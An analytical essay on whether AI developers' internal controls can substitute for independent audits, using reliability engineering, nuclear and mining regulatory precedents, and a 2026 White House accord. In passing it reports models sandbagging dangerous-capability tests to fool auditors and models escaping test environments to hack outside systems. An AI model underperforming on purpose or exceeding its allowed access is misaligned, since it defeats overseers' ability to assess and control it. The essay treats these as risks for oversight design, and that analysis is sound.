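Engineers often use the beta-factor model to estimate how much protection a shared cause takes away. In the simplest case, two checks have the same probability of failure on demand, p, which is the chance that a check fails when it is needed. An audit fails in this sense when it misses a serious problem. β is the share of failures whose cause disables both checks at once. In its handbook for risk analysts, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the model to split each item's failure probability into a common part, βp, and an independent part, (1 − β)p. The NRC considers the model useful when data on common-cause failures are scarce, as they are for AI.

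Both checks can fail in two ways. A common cause disables them together, with probability βp. Or each fails for its own separate reason, and because those reasons are independent, the probabilities multiply. Adding the two gives:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose that each check misses one serious problem in a hundred, so that p = 0.01.

| Arrangement | Chance that a problem gets past every check | Improvement on one check |
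|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.01 | – |
| Two checks, β = 0 | 0.0001 | 100-fold |
| Two checks, β = 0.1 | about 0.0011 | about 9-fold |
| Two checks, β = 0.5 | about 0.0050 | about 2-fold |

These values of β are illustrative, and none was measured on AI review teams. For industrial safety equipment, according to Rausand, the method in the international standard IEC 61508 gives values between 0.5% and 10%. Values for equipment in use may be higher. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested values of 11% to 20%, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%.

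If even one failure in ten has a common cause (β = 0.1), a second check loses more than nine-tenths of the benefit it would have if it were fully independent. Adding a third check of the same kind barely helps, because the common cause disables it along with the others. The chance that all three fail is still about 0.0010. A company that replaces an outside audit with several overlapping internal reviews may therefore get little more protection than one review would provide.

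An outside auditor can be less skilled than a second internal team and still catch more of what the first team misses. Suppose the internal team misses one problem in a hundred and the auditor misses one in ten, but their mistakes are independent. Together they miss 0.01 × 0.1, or one problem in a thousand, which is slightly fewer than two expert internal teams with β = 0.1 would miss. This is the best reply to the objection that outsiders know less than insiders, but it depends on the auditor's mistakes really being independent.

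The same arithmetic also supports relying on internal controls. A single check made ten times better would miss one problem in a thousand, the same rate as adding a second check with β = 0.1. If a developer could improve its internal team that much for the price of an outside audit, it would do better to spend the money on the team. But it would need evidence of the improvement, and a team's record against rare, serious failures is hard to establish.

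In the model, a shared cause disables every check at once, but in practice it might only weaken some of them. Rausand also points out that the model holds the total failure rate fixed, so reducing common causes appears to increase independent failures. The model leaves out how people react to a second check. An internal team might relax because an auditor is coming, though Brundage and colleagues expect developers who anticipate an outside review to invest in safeguards earlier.

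### A complex channel backed by a simple one

Two teams can work without any contact and still make the same mistakes, because some problems are harder than others. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that if one complex channel fails, the situation was probably a hard one, so the other channel is more likely to fail too. The chance that both fail is therefore the product of their separate failure probabilities plus a term for how far the same situations are hard for both, and engineers can rarely estimate that term.

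A model that deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous abilities is hard to catch, and an outside auditor who uses the standard methods may be fooled in the same cases as the internal team. This is a problem for the strict view that an independent channel cannot be replaced, because an auditor's independence does not guarantee that they will catch what the developer misses.

Littlewood and Rushby avoided the problem for one kind of system. Their work grew out of the difficulty of assessing the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either a primary or a secondary system can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and had to fail no more than once in a thousand demands. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and needs no software. It is simple enough that somebody might plausibly claim it has no faults, which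 nobody could claim of the primary system.

They call a channel "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. Assessors can't be certain of this, so they estimate the probability that the channel is imperfect. The chance that both channels fail on a given demand is then no greater than

p(A fails) × p(B is imperfect)

where A is the complex channel and B the simple one. Multiplying is legitimate here because B's perfection is a fixed fact about B. A hard case that defeats A does not change whether B contains a fault. The bound is also cautious, since it treats an imperfect B as failing every time A does.

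The result depends on several assumptions. B must be simple enough for testing and analysis to support a claim of perfection, and a single failure in the final testing destroys that claim. The two channels must share very little machinery. Assessors must also set aside a probability, C, for causes that could defeat both channels, such as a misunderstanding of what safety requires. The chance of failure is then at most

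C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

In the paper's example, C is 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000), the complex channel fails once in a thousand demands, and the simple channel has a one in a hundred chance of being imperfect. The total is about two in 100,000. Half of that is C, which better channels would not reduce. Britain's civil nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim a common-cause probability below 10⁻⁵, however good the evidence looks.

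An AI audit can't serve as the simple channel, because auditors weigh complicated evidence by methods that are still changing, and no one could seriously claim that they will never miss anything. The result fits a shutdown mechanism much better, such as a physical cut-off whose only function is to disconnect machines when an authorised person orders it. The result therefore gives more support to an independent means of stopping a system than to an independent audit.

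Even a simple channel is useless if nobody acts on it. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored fuel levels and could generate a warning. But the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both main fuel computers had failed, and the system still rated one of them as healthy after that computer had lost the ability to send commands to the pumps. Whether the device's warning reached the crew therefore depended on the system it was meant to back up. An AI auditor whose findings reach officials only after the company has edited them is in a similar position. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would avoid this problem by reporting to the government and the company at the same time.

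A second channel can also act when it shouldn't. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, an aircraft in a series of stalls rolled so fast that a monitor classified the true readings as faulty. The automatic reset that followed blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby therefore weigh the harm from false alarms against the benefit of a second channel. Anyone who wants to let an outsider stop a widely used AI system has to make the same comparison.

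### The employer's interest

A developer wants to release its models quickly, and it also decides whether they are too dangerous to release. Brundage and colleagues call this a "structural conflict of interest". It can affect even honest reviewers, because a deadline can narrow their review. The paper compares this to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, which it blames on excessive self-certification and deference to the company, with commercial pressure overriding safety concerns.

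In reliability terms, a shared employer is a coupling factor for every internal check, and it does the most harm where the checks matter most. A company has a strong reason to play down a finding that would delay its most important product, but no reason to hide one that costs nothing to fix. A team could therefore have an excellent record on ordinary problems and still fail on the one that threatens the company. Neither that record nor a single average value of β would reveal the weakness.

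An outside auditor who depends on the company's money still has a conflict of interest. Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, both had outside auditors. Brundage and colleagues treat the two scandals as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want lead auditors to own no shares in the company they audit, staff to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, and audit firms to keep audits strictly separate from consulting. A body modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors would inspect auditors' work and could revoke their credentials. At level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

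The Illinois audit would fail that last condition because the company pays for it, and so would the checks in the FRONTIER Act. Anyone who rejects internal audit because of who pays for it should have doubts about these audits too. Field studies in other industries offer evidence on how far payment by the client changes what auditors report. A supporter of the strict view can reasonably answer that an auditor with other clients can survive losing one, while an employee who is overruled can only accept the decision or leave.

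### Assurance that outsiders can verify

Customers, insurers and governments would have no way of knowing whether a developer's internal team was excellent, shared no faults with the people it checks and never yielded to pressure. A company with a poor team could publish the same statements at lower cost. Brundage and colleagues warn that careful developers then bear higher costs for no commercial reward, and that a scandal at one company can damage trust in the whole industry. They cite China's 2008 contaminated milk scandal, after which people distrusted other producers too.

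A company cannot replace an independent auditor by publishing all its evidence, because some of it has to stay secret. It may include trade secrets, customers' data, or details that would help someone misuse or steal a model. Someone whom readers have reason to believe must therefore see the evidence in confidence and report what it shows. The need is greatest between rival governments. The paper suggests that China and the United States might one day need level 4 audits to verify an agreement on AI safety, and neither would accept the word of the other's companies.

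Of the three arguments, this is the hardest to answer with better internal controls, because it applies even if those controls are good. However, the audit must be deep enough to deserve the trust people place in it. Financial auditors have long struggled with what the paper calls an "expectations gap", in which the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, though auditors have promised much less. A level 1 audit of an AI developer could easily create the same gap. Customers who took it as proof that a model was safe might be worse informed than if they had only the company's word and distrusted it.

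### Diversity without an outsider

A critic could accept the reliability argument and still see no need for an outside body. The calculation favours checks that fail for different reasons, regardless of who employs the checkers. Sizewell B's two protection systems, for example, serve the same power station. A developer could recruit reviewers with unusual backgrounds, give them their own tools and data, and keep them away from the people who build the models. This might produce more diverse checks than hiring an audit firm full of the developer's former employees.

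The critic is right about blind spots. The best reply is that a company can undo any diversity it has created. A manager who merges two tool sets to save money, or moves a reviewer onto the development team, brings back the shared fault, and nobody outside would know. Systems that look different can also share a weakness. In 1998, two kinds of backup water pump failed at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee, one driven by an electric motor and the other by a turbine. The NRC attributes the failures to the packing, the seal around the shaft, which both kinds of pump had. Somebody has to look for such similarities, and the people who chose the design are poorly placed to notice them.

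The objection does little to weaken the other two arguments. Reviewers with very different training still work for the same employer, and outsiders still can't verify how different they are.

The critic could still propose that an outsider inspect the company's internal controls once and, if they are diverse and strong enough, let them replace the yearly audit. The outsider would need the same access as an auditor to judge this properly. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers change their systems constantly, so a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. The outsider would therefore have to keep coming back, with the power to withdraw approval, which would again give the company an independent channel.

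## The view that replacement is acceptable when equal protection is shown

Supporters of the second view can accept most of what the strict view holds about shared faults and employers with a stake in the outcome, but they draw a different conclusion. They argue that if the point of an outside audit or off switch is protection, a developer that can show as much protection by other means should be free to use them, as long as someone other than the developer judges the evidence.

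For decades, regulators of aircraft, mines, workplaces, reactors, oil platforms and pipelines have let companies propose substitutes. Their rules give "equal protection" several meanings.

### Why a regulator might accept a substitute

Regulators often require a particular device or procedure because an inspector can easily see whether it is there. Such a rule suits the technology its drafters knew, but later designs may not fit it, as the FAA found with sideways-facing sofas in aircraft.

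Following a rule can even make people less safe, and American mining law makes exceptions for such cases. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) may change how a safety standard applies to a particular mine if another method would protect miners just as well, or if the standard would cause a "diminution of safety" there. Operators of mines with low coal seams relied on the second condition to challenge a rule that required protective canopies over the drivers of some machines. They argued that the canopies cramped drivers and blocked their view.

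A regulator that accepts only one means of protection can also keep old equipment in service, because companies delay upgrades that would trigger the requirement. The American nuclear industry made this complaint about digital reactor controls.

Whether a substitute gives equal protection depends on what the requirement is for. If legislators require an outside audit to find faults in a developer's safeguards, an internal team might find as many, and a regulator could compare the results. If they require it to give the public a judgement from somebody the company does not employ, an internal team can't provide that, however good it is. A supporter of the second view therefore has to settle the purpose of a requirement before asking whether a substitute serves it, and an audit may have both purposes.

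### Six legal tests

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable requirement and to tell the FAA how it did so. *Issue of type certificate*, also in the Code, allows the FAA to make findings of equivalence.

For mines, the test comes from the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977. MSHA's *Petition for Modification of Application of an Existing Mandatory Safety Standard* (2021) explains that either the mine's operator or the miners' representative may ask for a change. In other workplaces, an employer may apply to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for a variance, permission to protect workers in a way other than the one a standard prescribes.

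The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules incorporate many engineering codes, and a reactor's owner may propose alternatives to these codes. Offshore oil and gas companies may also propose alternative procedures or equipment to the US Interior Department's safety officials.

Pipeline companies that build large new gas transmission lines must install either valves that close automatically or by remote control after a rupture, or an "alternative equivalent technology". The rule is meant to prevent delays like the one after the 2010 explosion in San Bruno, California, which killed eight people. The company took about an hour and a half to stop the gas because workers had to travel to the valves and close them by hand.

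| Test | What the substitute must achieve | Who decides | Who must make the case | Does the provision give workers or the public a hearing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft designs, 14 CFR 21.21 | Other factors "provide an equivalent level of safety" | FAA | Applicant | No |
| Mines, 30 U.S.C. 811(c) | "No less than the same measure of protection" at all times, unless the standard itself reduces safety | Secretary of Labor, through MSHA | Petitioner, which may be the operator or the miners' representative | Yes. The government publishes a notice, and the miners' representative or another interested party may request a hearing |
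| Workplaces, 29 U.S.C. 655(d) | A workplace "as safe and healthful as" the standard would give | Secretary of Labor, through OSHA | Employer, on a preponderance of the evidence | Yes. Employees receive notice and may take part in a hearing |
| Reactor codes, 10 CFR 50.55a(z) | An "acceptable level of quality and safety", or proof that compliance brings hardship without a compensating gain | NRC's director of reactor regulation | Applicant or licence holder | No |
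| Offshore equipment, 30 CFR 250.141 | Safety and environmental protection that "equals or surpasses" current requirements | District or regional official | Operator | No |
| Pipeline shutoff valves, 49 CFR 192.179 | "Alternative equivalent technology" | Operator notifies the pipeline regulator and may generally proceed after 90 days unless the regulator objects or asks for more time | Operator, with a technical and safety evaluation | No |

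The NRC's test is looser than the others because an acceptable alternative need not be as safe as the code. The EU's test of "adequate" means for general-purpose AI models is similar. The NRC may also approve an alternative when complying with the code would cause hardship without a compensating gain in safety. A company that relies on this second ground is asking for relief from a burden and need not claim to match the code's protection.

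The mining test, as worded, is the hardest to meet. A method that protects miners better on average but fails under some conditions does not pass, because the test requires the same protection "at all times". That requirement is right for a safeguard against rare disasters, because average performance on ordinary days is little evidence of how a method will perform in a disaster.

Regulators can also vary how strong the proof must be. An OSHA applicant has to show that its method is more likely than not to be as safe as the required one. For a company that wants to run a rocket launch site, the Code of Federal Regulations sets a higher standard and requires it to demonstrate equivalence "clearly and convincingly". The rules for launching rockets use the same standard, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Equivalent level of safety* doesn't allow substitutes for some requirements. These include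 limits on risk to the public, such as a cap on expected casualties of one in 10,000 per launch. A launch company may propose a new way to stay within these limits, but it can't exceed them in exchange for some other benefit.

The pipeline test puts the most pressure on the regulator, because the company can generally proceed if the regulator doesn't respond. However, a company that wants to use manual valves must also show that automatic or remote-controlled ones would be infeasible for economic, technical or operational reasons. The regulator thus requires more evidence for the substitute that proved inadequate at San Bruno.

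Only the two labour laws guarantee the people at risk a hearing. Miners know whether a proposed method works at the end of a long shift, and they have a reason to speak up if it doesn't. This safeguard would be hard to copy for advanced AI, since most of the people at risk from a dangerous model neither work for its developer nor know how it operates.

### Going beyond what the rules already require

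The payment card industry has a more detailed test. Businesses that store, process or transmit card data must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies enforce through contracts. A business that has a legitimate, documented technical or business reason for not meeting a requirement as written may propose a compensating control. The control must satisfy several conditions:

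- It meets the intent and rigour of the original requirement.
- It gives a similar level of defence, enough to offset the risk that the requirement addressed.
- It goes "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements.
- It deals with any extra risk that comes from not following the requirement.
- It works now and in the future, so a business cannot use it to excuse a task it missed last year.

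The third condition stops a company from counting the same safeguard twice. In the standard's example, a business doesn't encrypt administrators' passwords sent across a network. It can't offer complex passwords and lockouts after repeated wrong guesses as a substitute, because the standard already requires both and neither stops an eavesdropper from reading a password in transit.

An existing requirement can still form part of a compensating control if it does not already apply to the item under review, or if the business combines it with something new. Suppose a device has a security flaw that its maker has not yet fixed. The business could put the device on its own section of the network, let only a few named machines connect to it, and watch all the traffic for attacks. Together these measures might protect the device about as well as a fix would.

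The condition would rule out much of what an AI developer might offer in place of an outside audit. An Illinois developer could not count its safety framework or its reports on new models, because the law already requires them. It would need a safeguard that was new or not required by law, and that addressed the risk of the company's own judgement being mistaken or biased. Hiring more reviewers under the same manager would not obviously address that risk.

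The business records its reasons, the risk and its evidence on a worksheet, and an assessor examines the control again every year. But many smaller merchants assess themselves, and the body that runs the standard trains employees of some larger companies to act as internal assessors. How strictly the conditions are applied therefore depends on an assessor who may be part of the business.

### How independent the judge should be

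IEC 61508, the international standard for safety equipment with electronic controls, requires more independence from the assessor when the danger is greater. It defines three degrees of independence. An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work being assessed but may belong to the same department. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation has separate management and other resources.

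For some stages of a project, such as the original hazard analysis, the required degree of independence depends on the worst consequence of a failure. For the stage in which engineers build the control system, it depends on the safety integrity level, a measure of how reliable the system must be. At level 1, a system that acts only when needed may fail between one time in 10 and one in 100. At level 4, the range is one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. More independence is required as the consequences become more severe or the integrity level rises.

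| Worst consequence | Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | Person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | Person or department |
| Several deaths | 3 | Department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | 4 | Organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the choice depends on the project. Reasons to choose the more independent assessor include a lack of experience with similar designs, greater complexity, and a new design or technology. All of these apply to the most capable AI models, and a law aimed at preventing mass casualties would fall in the bottom row in any case.

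Even in the bottom row, the assessor need not come from another company. A company may use its own unit skilled in risk assessment as the independent organisation if that unit is separate, in management and other resources, from the people responsible for the development. The US Navy's separate laboratory for checking submarine software is a plausible example. But a small company may have to hire outsiders even when the standard requires only an independent person, because everyone on its staff worked on the project.

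This is the best support in engineering practice for letting an internal unit do an outsider's job, but it is narrower than it looks. An internal audit team still depends on the board for its budget. The standard calls for separate management and resources, but its definition of an independent organisation doesn't address the profit the whole company makes from a favourable assessment. The standard was also written for controls whose required behaviour engineers can specify in advance, which gives an assessor something definite to check them against.

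### The NRC and digital reactor controls

American reactor regulation is a long-running test of the second view. For three decades the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required a particular kind of protection against shared software faults, then agreed to consider others.

A reactor's protection system monitors conditions such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down or starts emergency cooling when something goes wrong. Plants have several redundant divisions of this system, so that one broken component does not disable it. But in a digital system, every division may run the same program, so one programming error could disable them all. Testing can't rule out such an error. According to the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the agency's reviewers, digital systems are too complex to test fully, except for a few with relatively simple designs.

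By 1992, the NRC's staff regarded software design errors as credible common-mode failures, according to a later National Academies study of digital systems in nuclear plants. Benner and Arndt write in their history of the NRC's 1993 policy that the staff recommended treating such a failure as possible but unlikely, and requiring plants to have a means of coping with it.

The five-member Commission that heads the agency largely agreed in July 1993. The NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* sets out the decision in four points. An applicant had to assess whether its plant had enough diversity and layers of defence. The applicant had to analyse each possible common-mode failure for every event in the plant's accident analysis. If such a failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of doing the same job, or another job that would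 also protect the plant, with documented reasons to think that the same fault would not disable both. Finally, the main control room needed displays and manual controls that were independent of the safety computers and different from them.

The Commission was already less strict than its staff. It let applicants use realistic assumptions about accidents rather than the most pessimistic ones, because it considered these failures very unlikely. It no longer required the manual controls to meet the standards for safety equipment. The staff had also demanded hardwired controls, which run on direct electrical connections rather than software. The Commission replaced that demand with general guidance that reviewers would apply case by case.

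In April 2022 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, asked for a change to the NRC's policy on shared failures in digital controls. Campbell (2022), in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, argued that the policy was unusual in requiring plants to assume that a shared failure would occur and in accepting only diversity as a remedy. In the early 1990s the NRC had worried that nuclear plants lacked experience with digital controls and that there weren't enough standards for developing software. Since then, Campbell wrote, other industries had used digital systems widely for safety, and standards bodies had filled the gaps.

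Campbell also argued that diversity can fail when engineers build two different systems from the same mistaken requirements. Both will do the wrong thing and still pass tests against those requirements. Research on nuclear plant events had found that errors in requirements were the leading contributor. A second system also makes the plant more complex, and aviation experts had linked the complexity of diverse systems to errors that led to accidents. In one set of trials, researchers gave engineers designs with undisclosed defects. Using modern hazard analysis methods, which trace how a system's parts could interact to cause harm, the engineers found the errors earlier than the original projects had, or dealt with errors that the traditional approach had failed to address effectively.

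The cost of diverse backups discouraged plants from replacing obsolete equipment. One utility reported that digital upgrades to feedwater and turbine controls had cut emergency shutdowns associated with those systems by 74% to 95%.

These arguments show that diversity costs money and doesn't always work, but they don't show that good design is enough without it. The utility upgraded ordinary control systems, which run constantly, so their faults soon become apparent, whereas a fault in a protection system can stay hidden until an emergency. NEI represented the companies that would save money. Its example of a new policy had only three points and omitted the requirement for independent manual controls, although a company could include operators' manual actions among the measures it chose.

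Some NRC officials had come to share part of this view. Eric Benner, who headed one of the NRC's engineering divisions, described a balance between simplicity and diversity to a subcommittee of the agency's outside safety advisers (*Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital I&C Subcommittee*, 2022). He expected the agency to still require diversity in some situations, but thought the added complexity might make it the wrong choice in others.

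In August 2022 the staff asked the Commission to let applicants use risk-informed approaches, which weigh how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. Dorman (2022) proposed in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* that a plant might not need a diverse automatic backup even for its most important safety functions. The applicant could instead justify other design techniques or measures, or show that the failure would add little risk. The greater the effect on risk, the stronger the justification would have to be. Applicants could also keep using the 1993 approach.

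The staff did not accept good software development alone as grounds for this relief. Dorman wrote that current experience was "insufficient to establish confidence in quantifying the probability" of digital common-cause failures. For the most important systems, the staff therefore would not approve calculations that relied on better design to lower the probability of failure. Applicants would have to use cautious upper limits instead. The NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076 Digital I&C Guidance Development* (2023) describes the approach under consideration, in which the analyst assumes the failure will occur and calculates how much the risk to the plant rises.

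A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this. The increase in the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core is roughly

f × P(shared failure) × q

where f is how often the plant needs the safety function in a year, P(shared failure) is the chance that a common cause has disabled it, and q is the chance that everything else that could protect the core fails too. The following figures are illustrative, with f set at one in 1,000.

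| Plant | q | Increase if the shared failure is certain | Increase if the applicant may claim a probability of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong other defences | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Weak other defences | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Under its general guidance on risk, the NRC treats an increase of less than one in a million a year as very small and would not normally consider one above one in 100,000. If their software fails, the first plant is still at the edge of the very small range, but the second is far outside the acceptable range. The second becomes acceptable only if the NRC believes the company's estimate of how likely its own software is to fail. The NRC staff refused such estimates, so applicants had to rely on defences that would still work after the shared failure.

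Applicants must still assess the plant's diversity and layers of defence and analyse each possible shared failure. They must provide a diverse backup for any failure that would add significantly to risk, unless they can show that their other measures are adequate.

The staff also wanted to keep the requirement for independent manual controls, which NEI had asked to make risk-informed too. Dorman replied that without such controls, operators could not run critical safety functions by hand if the digital system failed. An applicant could still request an exemption or an alternative under the existing rules, and the staff would inform the Commission before deciding.

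The Commission went further than its staff on this point. It approved the new policy in May 2023, and the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* shows its edits. In 1993 the Commission had insisted on a last line of defence in human hands. Independent displays and manual controls are still the normal requirement, but an applicant may now propose a different approach "if the plant design has a commensurate level of safety". The policy does not define "commensurate".

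The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts established by Congress, thought the staff's proposal was reasonable but worried about the manual controls. Its *SECY-22-0076, "Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures"* (2022) called for manual ways to start critical shutdown and safety functions without relying on software. The proposal left out some of the 1993 discussion of such controls, so the committee asked the Commission to confirm that everything left unchanged still applied. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) confirmed this to the agency's reactor staff, using the example of the 1993 direction that the manual controls do not have to be hardwired. The committee was probably more concerned with keeping other parts of the 1993 discussion.

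The NRC staff's draft guidance for reviewers called for independent confirmation that a company's hazard analysis was correct and complete. According to the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, NEI objected that no analysis of accidents meets that standard, and that the technical review of hazards did not need to be independent. The staff agreed in part and reworded the passage, but held that a reviewer needs adequate grounds for confidence in a design when a plant has less diversity, because nobody can be sure that the design is free of shared faults.

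NEI also said that assuming the shared failure is certain was too conservative, and asked the staff to accept realistic estimates of its probability. The staff refused, though reviewers may accept a cautious probability below one if the applicant justifies it. NEI also suggested crediting a watchdog, a device that detects when a computer has stopped working properly and puts the equipment into a safe state, provided that it does not depend on the computer's own software. The staff agreed and revised the guidance to include an example of an alternative approach.

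The final guidance appeared in May 2024. Serious reactor accidents are too rare for experience to show yet whether the change has made plants safer. As a precedent, the change favours the second view, but a developer that followed it would have to show that harm would stay small even if all its internal controls failed together, however well designed they were. That is much harder to show for a general-purpose AI model than for a reactor.

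### What the tests have in common

In all six legal tests, the company must make its case to a public authority that can refuse. The authority must usually approve a substitute before the company may use it, and the pipeline rule at least gives the regulator time to object. Each decision concerns a particular design, site or employer, so a substitute that is good enough for one mine may not be good enough for another. The regulator can also attach conditions. OSHA's variances specify what the employer must do, and the agency, the employer or the employees may seek to change or revoke a variance after six months.

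The tests also need a definite requirement to compare against. An inspector who knows how quickly a standard valve stops the gas can check whether another device stops it as quickly. It is much less clear how many problems a competent outside auditor of an AI company would find, and without an estimate nobody can say whether an internal team finds as many.

These precedents are also limited because the companies were mostly replacing one of their own safeguards, such as a valve, a working method or a backup control system, with another, and the regulator remained in place. An AI developer that offers an internal team in place of an outside auditor is replacing the person who checks the safeguards. If no regulator reviews that exchange, the developer has removed the outside judgment on which all six tests rely. A law based on the second view would therefore need a competent public body, or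 somebody else outside the company's control, to decide each case and review it again when the model changed.

### Whether exceptions wear a rule away

Critics of the second view fear that once one company obtains a substitute, its competitors will ask for the same and the regulator will find it hard to refuse them. Each decision may look sensible while the protection declines. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the rocket boosters' seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

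The FAA granted, at least in part, most of the requests for cabin-safety exemptions that R.G.W. Cherry & Associates reviewed. That doesn't prove the FAA was lax, because applicants may have dropped their weakest ideas before applying, and the agency could impose conditions. But a regulator that considers one request at a time can easily miss the combined effect of several exemptions. Two substitutes might each be good enough alone but share a fault or rely on the same operator's attention.

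On 1 July, the NRC proposed a wider use of alternatives (Nuclear News, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, 2026). The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* reports that the proposal would let companies request alternatives to more of the requirements in section 50.55a, so fewer companies would need exemptions. A critic could see this as erosion in progress, since a departure that now needs an exemption would become an ordinary application. The NRC argues that the change adds flexibility.

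The best reply to the critics is that many similar requests are evidence about the rule itself. If many companies can show that another method works as well, the regulator should rewrite the rule for everyone and include the necessary conditions. MSHA did this in 2010 for high-voltage continuous mining machines, which cut coal underground. After allowing them mine by mine for years, it invited public comment and turned the conditions from those decisions into a general standard. A regulator that refuses every request learns less about where its rules fail, and companies may keep old equipment or quietly ignore a requirement that makes no sense for them.

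The reply works only if the regulator publishes its decisions, tracks their combined effect and withdraws approval when a substitute gives less protection than expected. It also assumes that the regulator will notice the shortfall in time. A mining machine with poor electrical protection may cause shocks or near misses, which inspectors can act on, before it kills anyone. A substitute for an independent check on a dangerous AI model might give no such warning, so a regulator would have more reason to set limits on substitution in advance, as the FAA does for rocket launches.

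## The view that internal controls should carry most of the load

Some people would put most of the effort into good internal controls, whether or not anyone has shown that these protect as well as an outside check. A regulator that accepts substitutes only on proof needs someone competent to judge the proof, and these people doubt that frontier AI has enough such judges outside the companies that build it. They argue that a developer's own staff know the models best, notice problems first and can act at once, while an outsider arrives late, needs access to dangerous secrets and may not understand what they see.

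### What developers know and how fast they can act

The people who trained a model know what changed between versions, which tests it failed and which workarounds they tried. An auditor has to reconstruct all this from documents and interviews, and by then the model may be out of date. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major frontier models come out about every 110 days, so three could appear between yearly audits.

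Developers sometimes use this advantage well. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A yearly audit could not have caught the problem that quickly.

Evidence on the other side appeared the next day. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, staff knew of the risks early but could not make their superiors act. An outside auditor might have known less but been harder to ignore, provided the auditor reported to someone other than those executives.

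The speed also comes mainly from the people who monitor models and respond to incidents. Internal audit is slower. Gomez and colleagues put even a "rapid" review at six to eight weeks. A company could keep its fast monitoring and have an outsider check it with little loss of time.

Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, makes a broader argument about speed in Gingrich 360's *The Golden Age of Super Intelligence*, warning that an onerous new bureaucratic process would hamstring American companies or drive them abroad. This is a serious objection to a law that makes every release wait for an official's approval, but a much weaker one to an auditor who works alongside the developers. Gingrich praises an agreement that includes such an auditor.

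### The White House accord

That agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. That day, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

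The accord followed several embarrassing disclosures. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic had described four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents from testing.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models commits to four layers of "controls and audits":

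1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
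4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

Three of the four layers are inside the company, so the accord supports self-policing, but not as a replacement for external oversight. A signatory that dismissed its outside auditor because its internal team was excellent would be breaking the commitment.

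The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. The signatories accept that it may make sense to write the steps into law later. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since applied some pressure through the 31 December deadline for developers to hire outside auditors.

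The text requires little outside oversight. It does not define "independent" or promise to publish the auditor's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. The auditor's task is also narrow because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. This makes the work closer to a compliance audit than to an assessment of whether the controls are adequate. The findings go to a committee of the company's board.

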